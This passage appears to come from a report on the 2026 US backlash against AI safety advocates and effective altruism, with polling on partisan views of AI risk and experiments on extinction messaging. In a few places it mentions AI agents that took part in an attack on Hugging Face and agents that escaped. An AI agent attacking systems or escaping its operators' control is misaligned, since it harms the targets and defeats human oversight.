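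The memo's claim about Amodei's connections has some basis. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was once Amodei's roommate, as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts. Sam Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. Amodei and his sister both say they aren't effective altruists. That may be true, or they may be avoiding a label that has become a liability. Even if they were effective altruists, that wouldn't show whether Anthropic can control its models. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies had chosen Amodei because his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil.

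Contempt for the movement extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. He had invested in an AI company, so he also has a financial interest.

### The administration's reasons

The administration also gave reasons that people can judge on their merits. The main one, argued by Trump and Sacks, is that new rules would slow American companies down while Chinese ones catch up. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, because someone else would still build the dangerous machine. But it is irrelevant to whether the machine would be dangerous, and Trump could have made the argument without calling the danger a hoax.

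According to Coxon, Anthropic's employees reason in much the same way. He said they understand the risk but won't slow down because they fear a less careful competitor would build powerful systems first, and he called this an arrogant gamble. If he is right, the administration and the company it attacks disagree less about strategy than either would like to admit, and both would have less reason to race if their rivals agreed to slow down too. About ten days after the "hoax" posts, the US government announced its AI talks with China.

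The second reason is growth. Data centres, chip factories and power plants are a large part of American investment, and AI companies have driven up the stock market. Forlini reports that the administration feared a slowdown could make the market crash, and share prices did fall in the days after Amodei's essay. Lost growth is a real cost of slowing down. But people who fear a crash also have a reason to want the warnings to be false, which makes it harder for them to judge the warnings fairly.

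Trump's family has a more personal interest. Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush* reports that ventures linked to his sons received a $620 million Pentagon loan and a Marine Corps robotics contract, among other things. It also notes that nobody has shown that money drives his policy. The family's interest still makes Trump's reassurance weaker evidence, just as Andreessen's shares weaken his.

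The third reason is distrust of companies that ask for regulation. According to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*, Trump's administration spent most of his first year back in office treating "safety" as a polite word for censorship or for a company's attempt to keep out rivals. On their podcast, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm in September was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections and competition from open-source AI. Sacks also said that existing laws were largely sufficient.

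The Dossier makes this case at length. It divides doomers into two groups, true believers around San Francisco and companies such as Anthropic, for which it says talk of danger helps to advertise a share sale reportedly worth $2 trillion. It argues that both groups think people like themselves should be in charge of AI. It says technology companies began by removing misinformation and ended up deciding which opinions users could see, and warns that "safety" rules for AI could go the same way. It also accepts that most of the people it attacks are sincere, which is unusual in this debate.

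Anyone who wants licences or compulsory tests should have an answer to this, since whoever decides which models pass would have a lot of power. But the article claims, without giving an example, that "plenty" of doomers have advocated something close to terrorism. It also says the two groups agree completely in a war on open-source developers, though someone who wants to stop AI altogether can hardly want Anthropic to control it.

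Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post quoted by ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). He argued that in both, a small group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good. The same description fits flood engineers. Judging any such group requires knowing whether its predictions are right and whether anyone can overrule it if they are wrong.

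### The case that the warnings were organised

Sacks's claim that someone manufactured the alarm can be partly tested, and The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tries to do so. The student newspaper starts with the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress, who had both taken donations from Anthropic, introduced AI bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and the newspaper traces both to effective altruist donors or employers. In August, METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page investigation of the attack. Its three writers had all previously worked with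 effective altruist groups.

The newspaper's best evidence concerns Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people shared the thread within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Somebody had probably told them in advance, though they may have read the interview and gone looking for him. In the next two days, Coxon appeared in the Journal, Wired, CBS News, Fox News and MSNBC.

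Coxon almost certainly planned his publicity, and probably had help. That is normal for people who resign in protest and want their resignation to be noticed. It doesn't show that anyone paid him or told him what to think. The Stanford Review tries to show that effective altruists exploited the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the attack, against its own interest, well before METR and Redwood wrote about it.

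The personal ties are weaker evidence than they seem, because effective altruist donors have paid for much of the research on dangerous AI. Suppose that 70% of the people qualified to investigate such an attack have worked for one of these donors' organisations. If an editor picked three investigators at random, all three would have such a tie about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and at least one would have it about 97% of the time. The newspaper also reports which people used to share a flat and whom one researcher used to date, but these details can't show whether the investigation got anything wrong.

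The Stanford Review concedes at the end that the recommendations could well reduce existential risk, then asks whether safety is only a cover for the network's "ultimate motives". It doesn't suggest what these might be.

Not all the organisers were on the left. Earlier in 2026, a group called Humans First published a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. More than 60 of his loyalists signed it, including Steve Bannon. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, which led some of Trump's allies to suspect it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. They may have been right about who started it. But if people treat a Democrat's support for regulation as evidence that it is a left-wing cause, and Bannon's support as evidence that the left is hiding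 behind him, no signature could count as evidence that the cause isn't left-wing.

### Ten thousand posts

In the study *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) argues that the attack on safety advocates was itself largely the work of people with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to spread warnings about AI.

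Johnston searched X for keywords typical of the backlash. With the help of AI tools, he collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Four of these were calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably explains the interest in METR.

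He found that some of the most active accounts belonged to people tied to Leading the Future, two other advocacy groups (Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks's podcast and the White House. Others, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype and presumably didn't coordinate his message with the Pentagon.

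Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so he belongs to the side under attack. Model Republic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it had already published a similar accusation in January. By the test for interested speakers, Johnston's interest matters least for claims that others can check, such as who employs the owner of an account, and most for his overall judgement of the evidence.

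The bigger problem is how Johnston chose the accounts. He looked for people who took part in the backlash, so his sample can't show how typical they were of its participants. Suppose 1,000 accounts attacked safety advocates that month, and 40 of them had ties to the industry or the government. If those 40 were also the most active, a list of the 50 most active accounts would include all of them. The share with such ties would be 80% on the list, but 4% among all 1,000 accounts. Those 40 accounts might still have written most of the posts, or reached most of the readers, which would support Johnston. To find out, he would need a random sample of everything people posted about AI safety in those weeks.

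The timing can't show coordination either. The backlash would almost certainly have started just after Coxon's resignation whether or not someone had organised it, because that was when people began talking about him. If the chance of such a spike is 100% with an organiser and 95% without one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05. A reader who thought organisation was 50% likely before seeing the graph should then think it 51% likely.

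A hostile researcher could use the same method on the other side. She would search for posts that praised Coxon, find dozens of accounts with ties to safety organisations, and plot a spike on 8 September. The Stanford Review did roughly this but did not include a graph.

Better evidence of coordination would be instructions, payments, or posts so alike that they were unlikely to have been written separately. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) offered something closer to this, pointing to suspicious similarities between posts by over a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. The government's part in the September campaign is clear without a statistical method, because the president, the Pentagon and the White House are part of the same administration and publicly attacked the same people in the same week. It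 remains unproven whether the investors and commentators were following a plan or simply agreed with the administration.

### How effective altruists answered

Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson, which made it hard for the movement to answer a memo. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, told AFP in November that he still preferred it this way, although it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to honestly misunderstand them, and that the movement could explain them better. He welcomed the attention and cited attendance at its mid-October conference in New York as a sign that the movement was growing again after the Bankman-Fried scandal.

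Robinson's main correction was that effective altruism is not the same as AI safety. He said that AI gets the most emphasis at the moment, but that global health and development have received much more of the money for many years. This is a good answer to people who think effective altruism is mainly about fear of AI, but it is less useful against the memo's charge that the movement prefers foreigners to citizens. A donor who pays for malaria nets in Africa is doing roughly what that charge describes, though Robinson and the memo's writer disagree about whether it is wrong.

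Another person at the conference, Shanil Wijesinghe, called effective altruism a values-based movement and "not an identity-based movement". Outsiders may doubt this because of who its members are. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men, and their average age was 32. These figures aren't evidence against any of their arguments, but a group this uniform is easy to caricature, and people who resemble each other can easily turn a set of values into an identity without noticing. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, said the movement's interest in AI had put him off at first, but he had since decided that he was "totally wrong about it".

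Forlini also said the attacks might give effective altruism its biggest platform yet. Public worry about AI seems to have grown during the campaign, though Coxon, Amodei and the escaped agents were also in the news then.

### Who replied to the claims

Coxon and Amodei had said that advanced AI might kill everyone and that companies should therefore slow down. The table sorts the main replies, as quoted in news reports, by the question each one addressed.

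| Reply | Is AI that dangerous? | Should companies slow down? | Who is giving the warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Yes, with a chance above 10% within ten years | It would lower the risk | |
| Researchers with low estimates | No, because abilities won't jump so suddenly | | |
| Trump | No, it is a hoax | No, China would catch up | The people who warned about climate change |
| Sacks | It is political theatre | Existing laws are largely sufficient | A funded "complex" |
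| The Pentagon's post | | | Effective altruists, who are un-American |
| The memo | | | A cultish movement, and Amodei |
| The Stanford Review | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | A network of donors and friends |
| Robinson | | | A movement with many causes |

Trump addressed the first claim, but his evidence was that other warnings had been hoaxes. The researchers with low estimates gave a reason that others can test by checking whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it isn't, the danger from self-improving systems, which worries Hubinger most, is further off than he thinks.

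Knowing who is making a claim is useful when a listener has to take that person's word for it. But most people who answered the warnings by describing who made them then treated the claims as settled.

Trump's actions were less consistent than his posts. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed the accord in which six technology companies agreed to have an outside auditor.

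## Opinion polls: has the public split along party lines?

Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans by September 2026, when President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. Three years earlier, Republicans had been more worried. Most of the differences between the parties are modest, though, and on several questions majorities of both give the same answer.

Pollsters measure such differences with the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. In the tables here, the gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, so a negative number means that a larger share of Republicans gave that answer.

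### How the parties changed places

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 31% of Democrats were more concerned in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but their figure fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. The parties reached similar levels of concern by moving in opposite directions, so the similarity doesn't mean that they had come to agree.

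Trust in the government and companies to handle AI changed more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with February 2026, under Donald Trump. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. About six in ten people in each party doubted in 2024 that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats doubted it.

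The Axios Harris poll of company reputations shows a similar shift. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. It also says that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. This claim is hard to reconcile with another result from the same poll, in which 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

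Several polls then came out around the time of the September campaign. Politico's began on 13 September, the day before Trump's posts, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives its results by how people voted in 2024. The London company that ran it, Public First, has the same name as the American network that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll on the pace of AI that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran at the end of the month. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's account of an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked about extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) includes an exit poll from the midterms. For the months before September, the best source is Annenberg Public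 Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives the results of two surveys of largely the same people.

| Poll | Sample | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023 | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Pew, 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 adults | The same | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | +13 |
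| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | The same | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Axios Harris, 2026 | US adults | OpenAI's reputation (a score) | | | −12 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) | +11 |
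| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, or half of them for some questions | A high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| CBS exit poll, November 2026 | Thousands of voters | Opposes a data centre in own community | Most | Most | |

### Where the parties differ and where they agree

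Gaps are easiest to compare within a single poll. ABC's asked about many sides of AI in the same week:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | +30 |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | +26 |
| Opposes a data centre in own community | 81% | 58% | +23 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | +16 |
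| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | +13 |
| Big chance that AI makes everyday tasks easier | 29% | 42% | −13 |
| Big chance that the US dominates AI technology | 25% | 41% | −16 |

The two largest gaps are on inequality and regulation, which divided Americans long before chatbots existed. The parties also differ on the environment, another long-standing division. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for environmental protection over the next ten years. But in Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to help medical research. In ABC's poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computers and a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

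Americans agree most broadly on keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to do this, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Nearly as many say the same about protecting workers. Labow notes that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans hold this view of both goals, and of promoting innovation. Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats care more about the environment.

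People can agree that humans should control AI without giving anything up. Someone who expects a superintelligence to escape its makers will agree, and so will someone who thinks no machine ever could. Questions that make people choose between two goods are more informative. *Trump and AI*, an unsigned results sheet from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, includes one. 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, so the parties were close even when voters had to choose.

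Competition with China makes it harder to choose between strict and light regulation of AI. Nearly half of Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that the US shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead means taking risks. In May, about six in ten Democrats told Fox News that they wanted the US to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But in a March poll by Napolitan News Service (2026), 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought that lightly regulated AI companies were a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China take the lead. The poll sampled only 1,000 people, so the six-point gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that Republicans care less about regulation whenever a question mentions China.

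Majorities of both parties can agree on a policy even when one party supports it much more than the other. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, researcher Shawn Patterson says the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", because majorities of both parties want more of it. His survey found a 24-point gap between the parties on that question. A senator counting votes can rely on the majorities, but the gap shows whether party matters.

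In the midterm exit poll, most voters saw AI as doing more harm than good, and most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. CBS had found earlier in the year that people objected to data centres because of their effect on the environment and local resources, so opposing one is a poor sign of whether someone fears AI itself.

### One gap worked out

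Politico's pollsters asked how great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity. The answers by 2024 vote were:

| Risk | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% |
| At least moderate | 61% | 72% |

The parties are 11 points apart (72% to 61%) on whether AI might destroy humanity. The gap is 9 points (43% to 34%) if we count only people who chose "significant" or "almost certain", and it disappears if we count only those who chose "almost certain". A newspaper could therefore truthfully report an 11-point gap or no gap, depending on which answers it counted.

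The 11-point gap is also subject to sampling error. If the sample included about 700 voters for each candidate (an assumed figure), the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 5 points either way, or a little more after weighting. The gap is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 6 to 16 points.

An 11-point gap is also of little use for predicting an individual's answer. Most Trump voters and most Harris voters see at least a moderate risk, so the best guess for a stranger is "yes" whichever way they voted. If the two groups are the same size, how people voted accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in answers.

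### Did Trump's posts move Republicans?

The figures for both parties fell between the September and October polls because the October figures count only people who saw a "high" risk, a stricter test than "at least moderate". In mid-September, 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and a month later 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Democratic figure fell almost as far, from 72% to 40%, so the Republican drop is not good evidence that Republicans were following the president.

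A fairer comparison is between Politico's top two answers and ABC's "high risk". On that comparison, the share falls from 34% to 24% among Republicans and from 43% to 40% among Democrats. The drop is seven points larger among Republicans, as we would expect if the posts had worked. But the difference might also arise because the two polls offered different answers and grouped people differently, since "Trump voters" include independents and some Republicans didn't vote. Politico also conducted its poll from the day before the posts to the day after, so its figures aren't a clean baseline.

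Approval ratings from two polls can be misleading to compare if many more people were undecided in one than in the other. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy in mid-September and 42% weren't sure. In October, when nearly everyone polled gave a view, about 68% of Republicans approved. (I calculated this from ABC's figures, in which some six in ten Republicans call themselves MAGA and 80% of them approved, compared with 49% of the rest.) Among Republicans who had an opinion in September, 40 out of 58 approved, or 69%, so support may not have changed between the two polls.

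Small changes in wording can reverse a pattern. In a poll that Fox News published before the September posts, people over 65 were more likely than people under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC asked about the development of AI and found that younger people were more worried than older people. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" in the Fox poll, so at least some of the 22-point gap in AP-NORC's poll must have existed before the campaign.

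We need the same question asked before and after, with the answers split by party. YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling* (2026) dates from 15 September, so by itself it provides only the "after". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, comes closer. It reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Republicans could still have grown calmer while Democrats grew more alarmed, but the two shifts would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

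Poll questions about regulation allow a rough comparison by party. The share of Republicans who wanted the government to do more was 53% in Annenberg's spring survey, 58% in its summer survey and 54% in ABC's October poll. For Democrats it was 77%, 80% and 80%. The two pollsters worded the question differently, and a four-point drop among about 500 Republicans is within the margin of error. These results show no clear sign that the campaign turned many Republicans against regulation, though some may have stopped fearing extinction and still want rules for other reasons.

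Republican opposition to local data centres grew before the campaign began, even though Trump strongly supports building them. Between the spring and summer surveys, it rose from 39% to 54%, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, and opposition among them grew by 12.5 points, so the change can't be due to a different set of people answering.

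A third round with those 1,241 people would be the best available test of whether opinion shifted in September. About 480 of them should be Republicans, enough to detect a shift of around six points in that group. But researchers couldn't easily separate the effect of the posts from the effects of Coxon, Amodei and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because all of these reached the same people in the same weeks.

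MAGA Republicans may approve of Trump's AI policy more than other Republicans do because they take their opinions from him. But people who already like his policies are also more likely to call themselves MAGA, and one poll can't show whether the approval or the label came first.

Opinions of Anthropic are a small piece of evidence that Republicans don't take their views of companies from the president. Early in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, yet the company's reputation in the Axios Harris poll differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats. However, many of the people polled may never have heard of the order.

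### Whether party predicts people's views

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found almost no difference by party. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, report that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. For benefits, the figures were 27.1% and 29.0%. (Their summary says that 84.2% of Republicans see AI as at least somewhat beneficial, but this is the Republican figure for risk. In their own tables, the benefit figures are 75.6% for Republicans and 75.5% for Democrats.)

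Age and views of science divided people more than party did. Among those aged 18 to 25, 57.4% saw AI as very risky for society, compared with 44.1% of those over 65. Among people who regard science as a legitimate authority, 36.6% expected large benefits, twice the share among people who don't. Eom and colleagues first gave everyone a description of AI, with examples that ranged from photo apps and self-driving cars to the military and law enforcement. The description didn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so we can't tell from this survey whether the parties agreed about those.

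Annenberg's summer survey suggests that party matters more for some questions than for others:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | People who never use AI | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the US over the next ten years | 41% | 36% | 54% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 71% | 63% |

Opinions about what AI will do to the country differ by 25 points between non-users and heavy users, but by only 5 between the parties. Party makes a larger difference than AI use to opinions about what the government should do. People who dislike AI have a good reason not to use it, so the gap between non-users and heavy users doesn't mean that using AI makes people like it.

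People's views on regulation also vary with what they expect from AI. In the spring survey, 83% of those who expected AI to be very bad for the country said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very good. This gap is wider than the one between the parties, but it compares the two extremes, and the most optimistic group was only about 7% of the sample. Annenberg published the results by party and by expectations separately, so finding out whether party still matters among people with the same expectations would require analysing the two together.

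Party affects answers most when a question names politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was still the smallest among the survey's eight issues, ten points below the gap on immigration. Voters don't yet clearly favor either party on AI. In ABC's October poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither.

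Politico's pollsters also surveyed over 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results, says that 45% to 51% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, favoured a pause in building more powerful AI. Supporters of different parties were cautious about fast development, especially in Europe and Canada. Politics made more difference in the United States, where 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

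One possible reason is that European voters haven't heard a national leader call the danger a hoax. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has argued for caution. But the United States also differs in having only two large parties and most of the leading AI companies, and a single week of polling can't separate these explanations. A party gap is also harder to detect in Germany, because a party with a tenth of the vote would have only about 200 supporters in a sample of 2,000, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

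Americans' trust in European regulators also differs by party. In March 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than trusted the United States to do so (36%). Among Republicans, about a third trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

### Distortion, values or trust

Some of these gaps can't be distortions, because the questions have no correct answer. A Republican who cares more about growth and a Democrat who cares more about rivers may agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it is moving too fast. A better understanding of AI won't necessarily bring them together, because the judgment depends on both what someone expects to happen and how much risk she will accept for faster growth.

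After the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, Democrats and Republicans swapped places in how much they trusted the government's ability to regulate AI. The swap may reflect party loyalty, or it may be a reasonable response to the change of administration. People who want strict rules had reason to expect less from Trump's officials than from Biden's, and people who think heavy regulation is bad regulation had reason to expect more. Loyalty would be the better explanation if trust had shifted in the same way on a matter where the two administrations did the same thing. Pew's question covers everything that regulators might do, so its results can't be used to separate the two explanations.

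The new gap over companies is a little more likely to reflect party loyalty, since the companies didn't change hands. But several of them moved closer to the administration, and Democrats may have judged that this would make them less careful.

Whether AI is likely to kill everyone, by contrast, is a question of fact, however hard to answer. Different values can't justify the 16-point gap in ABC's poll, though people may have meant different things by "high", since one person would call a 5% chance of extinction high and another only a 50% chance. A Republican who trusts the president more than he trusts the heads of AI companies can also honestly reach a lower estimate than his neighbour.

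The case for distortion would be much stronger if the same Republicans had lowered their estimate of the danger after the posts, without learning anything new about AI, and Democrats hadn't. We would also have to check whether some Democrats became more frightened simply because Trump told them not to be.

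## Experiments on labels, party cues and messages

An experiment can isolate the effect of a label, which the polls about September 2026 couldn't do. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to read the same statement attributed to either an "AI doomer" or an "AI researcher". The two groups then differ only in the label they saw and by chance. With enough people, the chance differences average out, and any remaining difference in their answers comes from the label.

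Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attaches "doomer" or "accelerationist" to an argument, or one that tells only half the participants that the person reassuring them about AI owns shares in AI companies. Researchers have randomly varied the headlines and politicians' statements people read about AI, and the warnings they get about a chatbot's politics. The evidence on labels and disclosed interests comes from related experiments, some of them about welfare, the climate and jars of coins.

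### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, by Swoboda and colleagues, discusses this complaint. The argument behind it is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, among other things, and that these draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues doubt each step. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the investment made people worry. Even if the worry had come first, more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

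Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing wouldn't vary with the topic.

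The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
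| The same | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

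Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the critics claim, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which is of borderline statistical significance and didn't recur in June. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15. So the headlines may have made present harms seem very slightly less important, but they didn't displace concern about them. People in the June study also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

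Participants saw the headlines once, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effect of two years of such headlines is unknown. Participants could also rate one worry higher without rating another lower, whereas people have limited attention to divide among their worries. The surveys included some rankings, which force a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

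The more serious version of the complaint is about funding, expertise and the attention of regulators, not newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result leaves open how talk of extinction affects these. A foundation that spends a pound on alignment can't also spend it on the problem of biased welfare algorithms. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar choice when it stopped focusing on bias but kept studying loss of control, though nobody has shown that talk of extinction was the reason.

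### A politician's statement, two months later

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages like those in a political campaign. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups each read a different statement by a fictitious politician, who either promised that AI and automation would create jobs, expected them to destroy jobs, or thought both might happen. A control group read nothing. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could go on, so they read it much more carefully than most people read politicians' statements.

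The table gives the control group's answers and then the differences from them, in percentage points.

| Group | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64% | | 45% |
| Optimistic statement | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced statement | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic statement | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

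The optimistic statement reduced demands for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. Left-wing and right-wing participants reacted similarly. Participants do not appear to have been defending an identity, probably because the politician had no party. Battiston and colleagues call the treatment "politicizing" AI, but participants could not tell whose side the politician was on.

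About two months later they questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between the groups, so the effect had apparently gone. If these people were spread evenly over the four groups, the margin of error on a difference would be about five points, so the follow-up could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points. This discussion paper hasn't been peer reviewed and deals with jobs, not extinction, but it is one of the few studies here with any follow-up.

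It also shows that what people say in surveys can be an unreliable guide to what they do. Nearly 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions, which were real ones on Change.org, but only about 3% signed.

### What message tests measure

Campaigners have tested messages about extinction more directly, though usually with less care. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers asked Americans for their p(doom), showed them one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous, and asked again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it. The average rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

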